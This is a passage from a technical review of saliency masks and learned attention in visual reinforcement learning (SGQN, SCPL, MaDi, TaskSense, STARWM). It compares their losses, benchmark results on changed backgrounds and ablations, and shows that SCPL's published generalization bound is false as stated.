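The first term is the ordinary classification loss for the label y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If a classifier gives a full photograph a 90% chance of showing a bird and the masked version 60%, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. A critic outputs a single number, not a distribution, so SGQN uses a squared difference instead.

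Ismail and colleagues replace the hidden pixels with random values from the normal range, whereas SGQN turns them black.

Their classifiers kept their accuracy, and the saliency maps shifted from the background toward the object. On handwritten digits, removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered accuracy faster than it did after ordinary training, which suggests that the classifier used those pixels. For a classifier of film reviews, deleting the highest-ranked words lowered the predicted probability by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. On synthetic time series, the maps improved for a convolutional network, but many of the scores got worse for a transformer. Training also took longer. A classifier of small photographs needed 124 passes through the data at 75 seconds each, compared with 118 passes at 24 seconds each with ordinary training.

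These experiments measured the quality of explanations and did not test classifiers on changed backgrounds. The claim that the loss helps a network generalize therefore starts with SGQN and depends on its own results.

### Predicting the mask from an altered image

SGQN's other loss trains the network to predict its own saliency mask. The agent takes a clean image s and computes the mask M. It then blends s with an unrelated photograph, an alteration written τ(s), and a small decoder network tries to reproduce M from the features of the blended image. The loss is

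L_SL = E[BCE(M̂(τ(s),a), M(s,a))],

where M̂ is the prediction and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction gives to the correct value. In the four-pixel example the correct mask is 1, 1, 0, 0. If the decoder predicts 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, the four losses are 0.11, 0.51, 0.22 and 0.36, with an average of 0.30.

The decoder plays no part in choosing actions, but it shares an encoder (the convolutional layers that turn an image into features) with the critic and the actor, so training it also affects them. To predict the mask from a blended image, the encoder has to keep the information about where the important pixels are, even when a photograph of a street partly covers them. The trained agent can also display an estimate of its own saliency map with almost no extra computation.

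In each round of training, the agent takes a step in the environment, stores the result and draws 128 stored transitions. The critic and encoder learn from L_Q + λL_C, and the actor learns as in plain SAC. Every second round, the encoder and decoder also learn from L_SL, at a lower learning rate. The overlays appear only in this update, so the critic and actor never train on blended images directly, although they depend on an encoder that does.

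Bertoin and colleagues argue that the two losses reinforce each other. The consistency loss reduces the critic's dependence on minor pixels, which makes its saliency maps sharper. Sharper maps are better targets for the prediction task, so the encoder learns features that are less sensitive to the background. These features in turn improve the saliency maps, and with them the masks in the consistency loss. The same feedback could also reinforce a bad selection of pixels, but they respond that the first masks are close to random and keep enough information for the critic to learn from.

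### Results on changed backgrounds

Bertoin and colleagues trained SGQN and five other agents for 500,000 steps on five tasks of the DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark, with five runs of each. All the agents were variants of SAC with the same network architecture. The closest competitors were SODA and SVEA. SODA, from Hansen and Wang, trains the encoder to give clean and altered images similar features. SVEA, from Hansen, Su and Wang, trains the critic on both kinds of image. SGQN, SODA and SVEA all altered images by overlaying unrelated photographs. The table gives the average returns on video hard.

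| Task | SAC | SODA | SVEA | SGQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 122 | 312 | 385 | 739 |
| Stand | 231 | 736 | 747 | 851 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 101 | 381 | 498 | 782 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 158 | 403 | 401 | 544 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 13 | 309 | 307 | 822 |
| Average | 125 | 430 | 468 | 748 |

On video easy, SGQN averaged 906, while SODA and SVEA both averaged 836. The difference was small on most tasks, and SVEA scored slightly higher on standing, 966 to 955. SGQN's advantage was larger on video hard, where the ground and shadows were gone. Its average fell by 158 points from video easy to video hard, while SVEA's fell by 368. The standard deviation of SGQN's video hard scores across runs was at most 57 on any task, far less than its lead on most tasks.

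The ranking stayed the same when Bertoin and colleagues changed how many steps the agents repeat each chosen action, a setting that affects results. The standard number differs between tasks. With four steps on every task, SGQN averaged 688 on video hard and SVEA averaged 437. Bertoin and colleagues also combined SODA and SVEA in one agent, because SGQN's two losses resemble the losses of those methods with saliency added. The combined agent averaged 401, lower than either method alone.

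### The contribution of each loss

To separate the effects of the two losses, Bertoin and colleagues added each one to SAC on its own. The last column below is the video hard score divided by the training score.

| Agent | Training | Video easy | Video hard | Share of training score kept on video hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 | 23% |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 | 46% |
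| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 | 40% |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 | 80% |

Both losses raised the training score a great deal, so part of the improvement over SAC comes from learning the task better, but that can't explain all of it. In the finger task, the agents with one loss and the agent with both all scored 985 in training, but on video hard they scored 352 with the consistency loss alone, 385 with mask prediction alone and 822 with both. In the cart task, plain SAC learned as well as the others, scoring 850 in training against SGQN's 839, but on video hard it scored 158 and SGQN scored 544.

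The agent trained with only the consistency loss gives the most direct evidence that masking helps, because it trained without overlays. Its video hard average was 362, almost three times that of SAC but still below SODA and SVEA, which use overlays and no masks. SGQN leads these two methods by a large margin only when it combines its mask with augmented images.

Using both losses raised the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. Adding those gains to SAC's score gives 126 + 236 + 249 = 611, but SGQN reached 747. The effect was strongest in the ball task, where SAC scored 101, adding each loss alone gave 190 and 203, and adding both gave 782. A virtuous circle would produce this pattern, but so would a task that gives very little reward for partial competence, because two small improvements can then turn a near miss into a catch. Bertoin and colleagues also show example maps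 that are sharper with the consistency loss than without it, which supports one part of the circle. They don't track the maps and features during training to show that each improves the other.

### Robot arms and a failure

Bertoin and colleagues also tested SGQN in a simulator where a robot arm either reaches for a red disc on a table or inserts a peg into a box. They trained for 250,000 steps without retuning the method, then changed the colours and textures of the table and background in three test environments. For this test they replaced the overlays with random convolutions, which alter colour and texture, because these better matched those changes.

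| Task and environment | SAC | SODA | SVEA | SGQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, training | 9.7 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.8 |
| Reach, average of three tests | −28.6 | −39.9 | −6.1 | 24.9 |
| Peg in box, training | −46.7 | 180.0 | 177.5 | 183.9 |
| Peg in box, test 1 | −59.6 | 16.9 | −21.3 | −72.0 |
| Peg in box, test 2 | −60.2 | 0.7 | 96.8 | 110.7 |
| Peg in box, test 3 | −48.8 | 73.6 | 40.5 | 154.6 |

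On the reaching task, SGQN had almost the same training score as SODA and SVEA but kept far more of it in the test environments, so its advantage there is hard to attribute to better learning. Its results on the peg task were less consistent. SGQN did best in two test environments and worst in the third, where it scored −72.0, below even plain SAC. Bertoin and colleagues suggest that the colours and textures in that environment are particularly difficult. But SODA scored 16.9 there, though with a standard deviation of 44, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why SGQN came last. An agent that depends on few pixels may fail badly when a new texture disturbs them, but nobody examined the failure closely enough to tell whether this happened.

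### SCPL extends the mask to altered images

SGQN computes its masks from clean images only. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the agent's focus therefore drifts when the image changes. Their method, SCPL, drops the mask-prediction task and applies the consistency loss to altered images as well. If s̃ is the altered version of image s, and M and M̃ are the masks for the two, the critic minimizes

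(Q(s,a) − y)² + (Q(s̃,a) − y)² + λ[(Q(s⊙M,a) − Q(s,a))² + (Q(s̃⊙M̃,a) − Q(s̃,a))²].

The first two terms train the critic to predict the same target value y for the clean and altered images, much as SVEA does. The terms in brackets apply SGQN's consistency loss to each image. Sun and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and kept the top 10% of pixels in the walking and standing tasks and the top 5% in the others.

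SCPL also has a dynamics model, which predicts the reward and the next image's features from the current features and action. It does this for both clean and altered images, so that the encoder keeps the information needed to predict what happens next. This should discourage the agent from using an unrelated background video, but it is less likely to make the agent ignore the walker's shadow, which moves as predictably as the walker does.

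The remaining addition is a policy-consistency loss, the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities for the clean image and for the altered one. Minimizing this loss brings the two sets of probabilities closer together. It updates only the final layers that choose the action, not the encoder.

#### Results

SCPL averaged 853 on video hard over three runs, compared with 747 for SGQN, the next best of the nine other methods. On video easy, it averaged 930, compared with 909 for the next best method. The table below shows the video hard results from the SCPL paper's own comparison.

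| Task | SVEA | SGQN | SCPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 385 | 739 | 818 |
| Stand | 747 | 851 | 953 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 498 | 782 | 924 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 401 | 544 | 675 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 307 | 822 | 897 |

The SGQN scores are identical to those Bertoin and colleagues published, and the two groups used different settings. In the walking and standing tasks, for example, SCPL repeats each action for two steps and SGQN for four. Bertoin and colleagues warn that this number strongly influences scores, so some of the 106-point difference may not come from the new losses.

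In SCPL's ablation, most of the gain came from the critic's losses. Plain SAC averaged 145 on video hard. Adding a single component raised the average to 275 with the policy-consistency loss, 403 with the dynamics model, and 733 with the critic's losses. The critic's losses and policy consistency together scored 819, and the full method scored 853. But the critic's losses combine training on altered images with masking. SVEA, which trains on altered images without masking, scored 467 in the same comparison. This suggests that masking contributes a good deal, although SVEA's result comes from a different implementation. No variant removes only the consistency loss on altered images, the step that most clearly separates SCPL from SGQN.

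Making actions consistent also doesn't help if the actions are poor. When policy consistency was the only addition to SAC, its score on the walking task fell from 228 to 197 on video easy and from 255 to 165 in the test with strongly randomized colours. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs, but they fit how the loss works, since it only keeps the agent's behaviour the same across images, and making that behaviour good depends on the other losses.

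Sun and colleagues tested three robot tasks: reaching, pushing a box, and inserting a peg. Averaged over the tasks, the scores were as follows.

| Environment | SAC | SVEA | SGQN | SCPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | −12.1 | 65.7 | 77.4 | 82.6 |
| New colours and simple textures | −26.6 | 48.5 | 36.7 | 73.6 |
| Complex images on the table | −23.1 | 46.7 | 42.0 | 65.1 |

Here SGQN did better than SVEA in training but worse in both tests. Its designers found the reverse for reaching and for the peg task on average. The pushing task accounts for much of this result. With complex images on the table, SGQN scored −17.7, SCPL −3.1 and SVEA −1.7, so neither saliency-guided agent beat SVEA, which relied on augmentation alone.

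The last test used CARLA, a driving simulator. Agents learned to drive along a highway at noon in clear weather, and their score was the distance they covered without a collision. Across five other weather conditions, SCPL averaged 352, SGQN 208, SAC 177 and SVEA 162. Most of SCPL's lead came from the three sunset conditions, in which it scored between 242 and 271 and SGQN between 39 and 63. SCPL still covered only about 40% of its training distance of 643 at sunset. In heavy rain at noon the scores were close, with SCPL at 442 and SGQN at 406, and SCPL's standard deviation was 199. Some of the five conditions also make the road slippery, so they test more than a change in appearance.

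#### The theorem about consistent policies

Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that their losses have no formal connection to the generalization gap. The SCPL paper gives a theorem that links the gap to policy consistency. The theorem starts from the same observation as Cherepanov and colleagues, that changing the background amounts to changing the policy while the task stays the same. Let π_o be the agent's policy on the original images, π_p its policy on perturbed images, and η(π) the expected return of a policy π.

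The theorem measures the difference between two policies by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in action probabilities. An agent that jumps 95% of the time with one background and 40% of the time with another has a distance of ½(0.55 + 0.55) = 0.55. Let *d* be the largest such distance in any state. The advantage A(s,a) is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, and ε is the largest advantage in size. Sun and colleagues state that

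η(π_o) − η(π_p) ≤ 2εγd²/(1−γ)².

The form of this bound comes from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, who wanted to know how far a training update could safely move a policy. With π_o in place of their old policy and π_p in place of their new one, their result becomes

η(π_o) − η(π_p) ≤ −Σ_s ρ_o(s) Σ_a π_p(a|s) A_o(s,a) + 4εγd²/(1−γ)².

Here A_o is the advantage under π_o, and ρ_o(s) counts how often π_o visits state *s*, with later visits discounted. The double sum is the immediate loss in return from choosing different actions, and the d² term accounts for the further loss from ending up in different states. SCPL's theorem has a d² term but no counterpart to the sum. This matters most when the policies are similar, because the sum can be proportional to *d*, which is much larger than d² when *d* is small.

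A simple case shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose there is one state, and at every step the right action earns 1 and the wrong action earns 0. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always acts correctly has a return of 100. If a new background makes it choose the wrong action once in 1,000 steps, its return falls to 99.9, a loss of 0.1. Since *d* is 0.001 and ε is 1, the theorem's bound on the loss is 2 × 0.99 × 0.001²/0.01² = 0.02. The true loss is five times that, and the missing sum accounts for the whole loss. For large differences, the bound is too loose to be useful. If the agent errs once in ten steps, the bound exceeds the full return of 100, so it rules nothing out.

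The proof splits the returns incorrectly. When both policies have chosen the same actions before time *t*, it treats their whole returns as equal, even though the policies may still choose differently at time *t* or later. Schulman and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the immediate cost as a separate term. During training they can also choose each update to make that term favourable, whereas nobody chooses how a new background will change an agent's actions.

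The proof can be repaired with two results that Sun and colleagues give themselves. One writes the difference in return as a discounted sum of advantages, and the other limits each expected advantage to 2dε. Together they give

η(π_o) − η(π_p) ≤ 2dε/(1−γ).

In the example, this allows a loss of 0.2, which covers the true loss of 0.1. The repaired bound still supports the claim that more consistent policies have a smaller worst-case loss, but the guarantee improves more slowly. Total variation distance is at most √(D_KL/2), so when the KL divergence shrinks by a factor of 100, the repaired bound shrinks only by a factor of 10, while the published bound would shrink by a factor of 100. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) finds the same square-root dependence in the worst-case loss from a trust-region update.

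Even the repaired bound does not closely match SCPL's training. It depends on the largest difference over all states between training and test images, while the policy-consistency loss lowers an average difference between clean and artificially altered images. The bound also does not involve saliency, and SGQN's losses and SCPL's masking terms still have no theoretical link to the generalization gap.

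### Later work

Several of SCPL's designers later used saliency masks in agents that train without rewards. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recorded images and actions, then gave them a small sample of rewards for a new task and tested them without further training. Their method, SRCP, trains the encoder to predict the next image's features from the current image and action, and to infer the action from two successive images. It makes both predictions twice, once from the full image and once from a version that keeps only the most salient pixels. A weight β controls how much the masked predictions count.

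Varying β tests the mask more directly than SCPL's ablation does, because at β = 0 the agent still learns all the predictions from full images. On four walker tasks, the average return was 341 at β = 0, 439 at β = 0.5 and 396 at β = 1. An agent without any of the prediction losses scored 345, so predicting from full images didn't help on these tasks, and the whole gain came from the masked images. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues removed all the prediction losses in four kinds of environment. The average return fell from 485 to 352 for a four-legged robot but only from 602 to 600 for a running cheetah. These are good results for saliency as an aid to learning, but they don't show that it protects against new backgrounds, because the tests changed the task and kept the appearance the same.

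*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, published in July 2026, describes T2RD, a competing method that doesn't use saliency targets. T2RD splits the features of each image into a part for the task and a part for the visual style, and gives only the first to the agent. It trains on a mixture of photograph overlays and random convolutions. On video hard, T2RD scored 725 on the cart task, well above SGQN's published 544, and was slightly ahead on standing and finger spinning. SGQN was far ahead on walking, with 739 against 444, and on the ball task, with 782 against 616. Across the five tasks, T2RD averaged 703 and SGQN 748. The comparison leaves out SCPL, whose published scores are higher than T2RD's on every task except the cart.

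## Masks and attention learned from reward and prediction

SGQN and SCPL compute their masks from the critic's saliency map. An agent can also learn a mask as the output of a small network, without a saliency map to imitate. What the mask keeps depends on its training signal. Researchers have tried the critic's loss, differences in return, and predictions about frames and actions.

### A mask trained on the critic's loss

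*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) puts a small network called the masker in front of the actor and the critic. The masker reads one colour frame and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the rest of the agent receives the frame multiplied by these numbers. Unlike SGQN, which uses masks only in training, MaDi also masks every frame the trained agent receives.

The masker has three convolutional layers and about 10,000 parameters, or 0.2% of the agent. Each layer combines a pixel with its eight neighbours, so each mask value depends on a 7 × 7 block of pixels. A new sky therefore can't change the mask over the middle of the walker's body. This partly answers Horsch and colleagues' objection to masks computed from the whole image. But the masker uses only nearby colour and texture, so it can't distinguish a red target from a bus of the same red in a video.

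Grooten and colleagues call a pixel p_i in an image ŝ a distraction if, for any given action a, the optimal policy π*(a|s) and the optimal value Q*(s,a) stay constant as p_i varies over all its possible values and the other pixels stay fixed. Then ∂Q*(ŝ,a)/∂p_i = 0, so the ideal critic's saliency map is zero at that pixel.

They conclude that an agent can safely hide distractions, but the definition applies to one pixel at a time. Changing a single pixel of the walker's knee doesn't obscure where the knee is, so the best action and its value stay the same. By this definition, every pixel of the knee is a distraction, yet hiding all of them together would do harm. Features that carry the same information raise a similar problem. If the ideal agent can read the walker's pose from either its body or its shadow, it can do without either one, but hiding both would do harm.

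#### Why the loss protects needed pixels but rarely hides useless ones

The masker learns only from the critic's loss, which is half the squared error. Suppose a linear critic sees two pixels, and the mask starts at 1 for both. The knee pixel has brightness 0.5 and weight 80, and the sky pixel has brightness 0.8 and weight 5. The critic's estimate is 40 + 4 = 44, so if the target is also 44, the loss is zero.

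Halving the mask over the knee lowers the estimate to 24 and raises the loss to 200, so training strongly pushes the mask back up. Hiding the sky lowers the estimate to 40, for a loss of 8, but the critic can remove that error by raising the knee's weight to 88. The loss is then zero whether the sky is visible or hidden, so training doesn't push the mask over the sky either way.

Data augmentation provides the missing incentive to hide the sky. MaDi's overlays average each frame with an unrelated photograph. If we ignore the effect on the knee, a black patch of photograph changes the sky's brightness to 0.4 and a white patch changes it to 0.9. The critic's estimate then varies between 42 and 44.5, while the target stays at 44. Hiding the sky removes this error, but so does lowering the critic's weight for the sky to zero, which requires no mask. MaDi may depend on its overlays because they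 create this error. Without them, it averaged 183 on video hard, barely above plain SAC's 175.

*DeGuV* (2025), which uses depth to guide its mask, argues that distractions leave the optimal values unchanged, so minimizing the critic's loss both teaches the task and masks the distractions. But in the example, a critic can reach the same loss with the sky unmasked, so minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee that distractions are masked. Needed pixels can also be masked. With a different augmentation, Grooten and colleagues occasionally saw masks that turned the entire frame black.

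#### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

MaDi is SVEA with a masker added, so comparing the two isolates the masker's effect fairly well. Grooten and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps on clean images of six tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the average returns.

| Test | SAC | SVEA | MaDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment | 642 | 875 | 865 |
| Video easy | 563 | 845 | 863 |
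| Video hard | 175 | 481 | 664 |
| Distracting Control Suite, intensity 0.1 | 195 | 363 | 459 |

The masker made little difference on video easy. On video hard it added 183 points, even though MaDi's training score was slightly lower than SVEA's, so better learning of the task can't explain the gain. The largest improvement was in the ball task, where the score rose from 327 to 758, with standard errors of 59 and 135. In the walking task MaDi scored slightly lower than SVEA, 504 to 526. SGQN, which Grooten and colleagues reran, averaged 626 on video hard.

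They also tested agents on a real robot arm, a UR5 with a camera on its tip. The camera faced a monitor showing a red disc, and the reward grew as the disc came closer to the camera and to the centre of its view. Agents trained for 100,000 steps with a white background and were then tested with videos playing behind the disc. Near the end of test episodes, MaDi earned a reward of 0.74 per step and SVEA earned 0.47.

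MaDi also earned more reward than SVEA in training, 1.95 to 1.18. MaDi kept 38% of its training reward in the test and SVEA kept 40%, so MaDi scored higher in both settings but did not lose a smaller share when the background changed. Grooten and colleagues chose videos without strong reds because the reward calculation counted red pixels. A masker that kept anything red would therefore have passed this test. They suggest testing MaDi with other red objects in view, which would require a different way to calculate the reward.

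### Comparing similar images with different returns

The critic's loss is a sum over single images. In *Gaze on the Prize*, Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025) instead trained attention by comparing images. They reasoned that if two images look alike but come from episodes with different returns, whatever differs between them probably matters for the task.

Their agent multiplies its feature map by one soft spot of attention, a two-dimensional bell curve. Two parameters set its centre and three set its width, height and tilt. During training, the agent stores the features of past frames along with the returns of their episodes. For a stored frame *a*, it finds the 16 most similar frames, then picks one with a higher return (+) and one with a lower return (−). The loss is

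max(0, D(z_a,z₊) − D(z_a,z₋) + 0.5).

Here z is a frame's feature map after attention, and D is one minus the cosine similarity, so identical features have a distance of 0. Suppose the frames show a robot holding a peg near a cube, and the attention is on the bare table. All three frames look much the same there, so both distances are 0.1 and the loss is 0.5. If moving the attention to the tip of the peg changes the distances to 0.1 and 0.7, the loss falls to zero. The loss adjusts only the attention, not the encoder. Another term keeps the bell curve from shrinking to a point or spreading over the whole image.

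A difference in return is only a rough guide to what matters. Two frames can come from episodes with different returns because the agent acted differently afterwards, and neither frame may show the cause. The loss also pulls frame *a* toward the frame with the higher return and away from the one with the lower return, even when *a*'s return is closer to the lower one.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot manipulation and counted the steps an agent needed to reach a 50% success rate. The largest improvement was in poking a cube with a peg, where a standard PPO agent needed 2.52 times as many steps as the full method. In pushing a T-shaped block, attention trained only by the ordinary reinforcement learning loss made the agent 1.17 times as efficient as the standard one, and adding the contrastive loss raised this to 1.87 times. The extra computation slowed each step, but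 the agent still reached that success rate in 20% less time.

These results measure learning speed, not generalization. Lee and colleagues added distractor objects that resembled the relevant ones, and the contrastive loss helped more in these cluttered scenes. But the agents faced the same kind of clutter in training and testing, so we can't tell how the attention would respond to an unfamiliar scene. The method also needs returns that vary, because if almost every episode earns nothing, there are almost no better frames to compare with worse ones.

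### From redrawing frames to predicting actions

Before MaDi, Wu, Khetarpal and Precup (2021), in *Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, tested attention trained by reward alone on four Atari games and found that it could make an agent perform better or worse than one without attention. They proposed training the mask without reward, on the task of redrawing one frame of a game with the help of another.

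The network takes a source frame x_s and a target frame x_t from the same game. With Φ for a frame's features and Ψ for its mask, a decoder has to redraw the target from

(1 − Ψ(x_s))(1 − Ψ(x_t))Φ(x_s) + Ψ(x_t)Φ(x_t).

The features come from the target wherever its mask is 1, and from the source wherever both masks are 0. A penalty on the size of the target's mask discourages the network from letting all of the target's features through. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the maze looks the same in both frames, so the decoder can take it from the source, but the characters have moved, so the target's mask has to let them through.

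Agents with these masks learned faster and scored higher than the same agents without them. A mask network trained on *Journey Escape* or *Assault* also helped new agents learn *Asteroids* and *Carnival*, games it had never seen. This is a kind of generalization by the mask network, not by a trained agent. The signal is poorly suited to video backgrounds, because a moving video changes between frames just as the characters do.

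#### TaskSense

Two methods from 2026 replace this signal with one based on the agent's actions. Both extend DreamerV3, a world-model agent that compresses each frame into a code, learns how its actions change the code, and trains its policy on imagined sequences of codes. To keep the code informative, a decoder reconstructs the frame from it. The reconstruction error is summed over pixels, so a background that fills most of the frame can dominate the code even if it is irrelevant to the task.

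*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) filters each frame before DreamerV3 encodes it. The 64 × 64 image is divided into an 8 × 8 grid, and a small network gives each cell a probability of receiving attention. The network computes these probabilities from the previous code, so the agent selects where to look before it receives the new frame. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so several cells can receive full attention at once. The agent draws a random mask from the probabilities in training and uses the probabilities themselves as the mask in testing. The decoder reconstructs only the masked image, and it also receives the mask so that it doesn't have to infer which parts are missing.

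Two added losses shape the attention. The sparsity loss is the average attention probability, which falls as the agent looks at less of the image. On its own, this loss would lower attention everywhere. The other is an inverse dynamics loss, which trains the agent to predict its action from the change in its features between two successive frames. The agent can infer something about the torque it applied at the walker's knee from how the knee bends, but not from a change in the sky.

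Islam and Huber trained each agent for 500,000 steps, with five runs per task. In the distracting version, a new photographic background appeared at every step.

| Task | Clean: TaskSense | Clean: DreamerV3 | Distracting: TaskSense | Distracting: DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Cheetah run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Hopper hop | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
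| Walker stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| Average | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

With distractions, TaskSense scored higher than DreamerV3 in every task, but nearly all of its lead came from the running and walking tasks. Both agents failed at the cartpole and hopper tasks. Filtering also hurt performance on clean images, where TaskSense scored about a third lower than DreamerV3 in the walker's running task. Islam and Huber don't describe a separate set of unseen backgrounds. Like those of Lee and colleagues, their scores therefore measure how well an agent learns amid distractions, and they aren't comparable with the scores of SGQN or MaDi, which trained on clean images.

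Without the inverse-dynamics loss, returns fell substantially in the two tasks that Islam and Huber checked, and the attention became diffuse. In the cheetah task, by contrast, the agent trained with the full method attended mainly to the legs. Returns also dropped significantly when fixed masks replaced the random ones. Islam and Huber explain that random masks expose the agent to many partial views of each scene. This resembles data augmentation, so part of the benefit may come from the variety of the masks rather than from which parts of the scene they select.

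Training on inverse dynamics doesn't remove the need for pressure to mask the input, either. *Ignorance is Bliss* (2023) trained networks on recorded observations and actions and found that minimizing the inverse-dynamics loss alone did not always produce robust features. Adding a learned mask that removes as much of the input as possible produced more robust features than random masks or dropout did. A useful mask seems to need one loss that protects important content and another that removes the rest. In MaDi, the overlays provide the pressure to remove.

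### When the background is predictable too

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) adds a second signal to inverse dynamics. Its agent has four learned queries, each of which attends to an 8 × 8 grid of image features. The attended features go to the part of DreamerV3 that predicts what happens next. A separate stream processes the rest of the image and helps reconstruct the frame, but does not influence the agent's actions.

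The second signal compares frames over time. Let u_t summarize the attended content at step *t*, and let ũ summarize that of a random frame, usually from another episode. The loss is

−log σ(u_t·u_{t+1}/τ) − log σ(−u_t·ũ/τ),

where τ is 0.1 and σ is the same function as in the formula for the sparse gates. If the dot product is 0.3 for the next frame and −0.3 for the random one, each term is about 0.05. If it is 0.3 for both, the second term rises to 3.05. The loss therefore favours content that stays similar within an episode and differs between episodes.

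Only these two losses train the attention. Zhang and colleagues tested this restriction on the walking task, with a random video frame behind the walker at each step. The full method scored 873. The score fell to 181 when errors in redrawing the image and predicting the next state also trained the attention, and to 135 when the prediction errors alone trained it. In the cheetah task, adding the redrawing and prediction errors to the two losses left the attention almost uniform across the image.

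#### Random frames and continuous video

The main experiments used two kinds of video background. In one, each step showed a random frame of a clip, and agents trained for 1 million steps. In the other, the clip played in order, and agents trained for 3 million steps. Each agent used the same pool of clips in training and testing, with three runs per task. R2-Dreamer, one comparison method, is a world model without a decoder. STARWM-R adds a reward head to STARWM. This head predicts the current reward from the attended features, and its error also trains the attention.

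| Task and background | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | STARWM | STARWM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk, random frames | 517 | 158 | 851 | 873 |
| Walker walk, continuous video | 327 | 936 | 905 | 857 |
| Cartpole swing-up, random frames | 144 | 140 | 563 | 651 |
| Cartpole swing-up, continuous video | 160 | 652 | 308 | 771 |
| Reacher, random frames | 450 | 66 | 690 | 657 |
| Reacher, continuous video | 881 | 947 | 391 | 789 |
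| Ball in cup, random frames | 23 | 239 | 98 | 303 |
| Ball in cup, continuous video | 118 | 359 | 114 | 304 |

With random frames, STARWM did well in most tasks because little in the image besides the agent's body is consistent from one step to the next. A continuous video is also consistent, and it differs between episodes, so it satisfies the second loss as well as the agent's body does. In the cartpole task with continuous video, STARWM's attention settled near the ends of the track instead of on the cart. With the reward head, the attention followed the cart and pole, and the score rose from 308 to 771.

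STARWM has a different weakness on Reacher, where an arm has to touch a disc that stays still during each episode. The disc doesn't help predict the agent's actions, so inverse dynamics doesn't train the model to attend to it. The second loss can make up for this with random frames, because the disc's position changes only between episodes. With continuous video, the model can use the video to reduce that loss instead, and STARWM scored only 391.

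Zhang and colleagues confirmed this explanation in an environment built to test it, where a second object stayed still throughout each episode and didn't respond to actions. They trained a separate network to predict the object's position from the agent's internal code. The network could account for about 80% of the variation in position when the background frames were random, but at most 13% when the background was continuous video.

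The reward head only partly solves the problem. In Reacher with continuous video, it raised the score to 789, but the original DreamerV3 scored 881 without any attention. In the ball task, it raised the score from 114 to 304, while STARWM scored 948 on clean images. Inverse dynamics also depends on timing. When the effects of actions appeared one step late in another test, the share of attention on the controlled object fell from 0.85 to 0.44. It recovered to 0.82 when the agent predicted each action from the later pair of frames, in which the effect appeared.

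### What each signal says about relevance

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of a scene by whether the agent can control them and whether they matter for reward. A walker's body has both properties, and an unrelated video has neither. Things with only one of these properties are harder cases, such as a fixed target, which matters for reward but doesn't respond to actions, or a shadow, which responds to actions but doesn't matter for reward. The table uses these two properties to compare the signals.

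| Training signal | Content it favours | Relevant content it can miss | Irrelevant content it can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's loss | Anything that helps predict the return | Little, once the critic relies on it | Background that does no harm in training |
| Differences in return | What separates better from worse episodes | Everything, if returns are equal | Coincidences among stored episodes |
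| Redrawing one frame from another | What changes between frames | Fixed targets | A moving video |
| Predicting actions | What the agent moves directly | Fixed targets and delayed effects | The agent's shadow |
| Similarity over time | What is stable within an episode but differs between episodes | Objects that move on their own | A continuous video |
| Predicting the current reward | What indicates the reward now | What matters only later | A scoreboard or timer |

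Islam and Huber acknowledge that their method treats control and relevance as the same thing. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) proves that this can fail. An agent that keeps only the information needed to infer its actions may merge two states that require different behaviour. In the paper's counterexample, such an agent gets half the best possible return. Predicting the current reward as well doesn't help if the two states give the same reward now and differ only in what follows. The critic's loss avoids this particular problem because its target includes future rewards.

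None of these signals reliably distinguishes a proxy feature from an intended one. For example, a walker's shadow moves with the agent's actions and can help predict both the current reward and the return. MaDi's overlays cover both the body and the shadow, so training on them doesn't particularly encourage the mask to hide the shadow. The experiments can't show whether STARWM's attention would follow a shadow, because their video backgrounds removed the ground during both training and testing.

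## Data augmentation as the rival explanation

MaDi's mask barely improved performance on unfamiliar backgrounds until the agent also trained on frames blended with photographs. SGQN and SCPL also train on altered images, so the altered images may explain why all three agents are robust, with attention adding little. A critic that has learned the value of a pose in front of thousands of unrelated photographs should also handle a video background, whether or not the agent selects any pixels.

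### What each method alters

Weak alterations move the image slightly, for example by cutting an 84 × 84 window out of a 100 × 100 frame or shifting the frame by up to four pixels. They help an agent learn from fewer steps but do little for unfamiliar scenes. Strong alterations change how the scene looks. A random convolution passes the frame through a layer with random weights, which changes colours and textures. The overlay, which Hansen and Wang introduced, averages the frame *s* with a photograph *p* from a collection of 1.8 million scenes:

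τ(s) = 0.5·s + 0.5·p.

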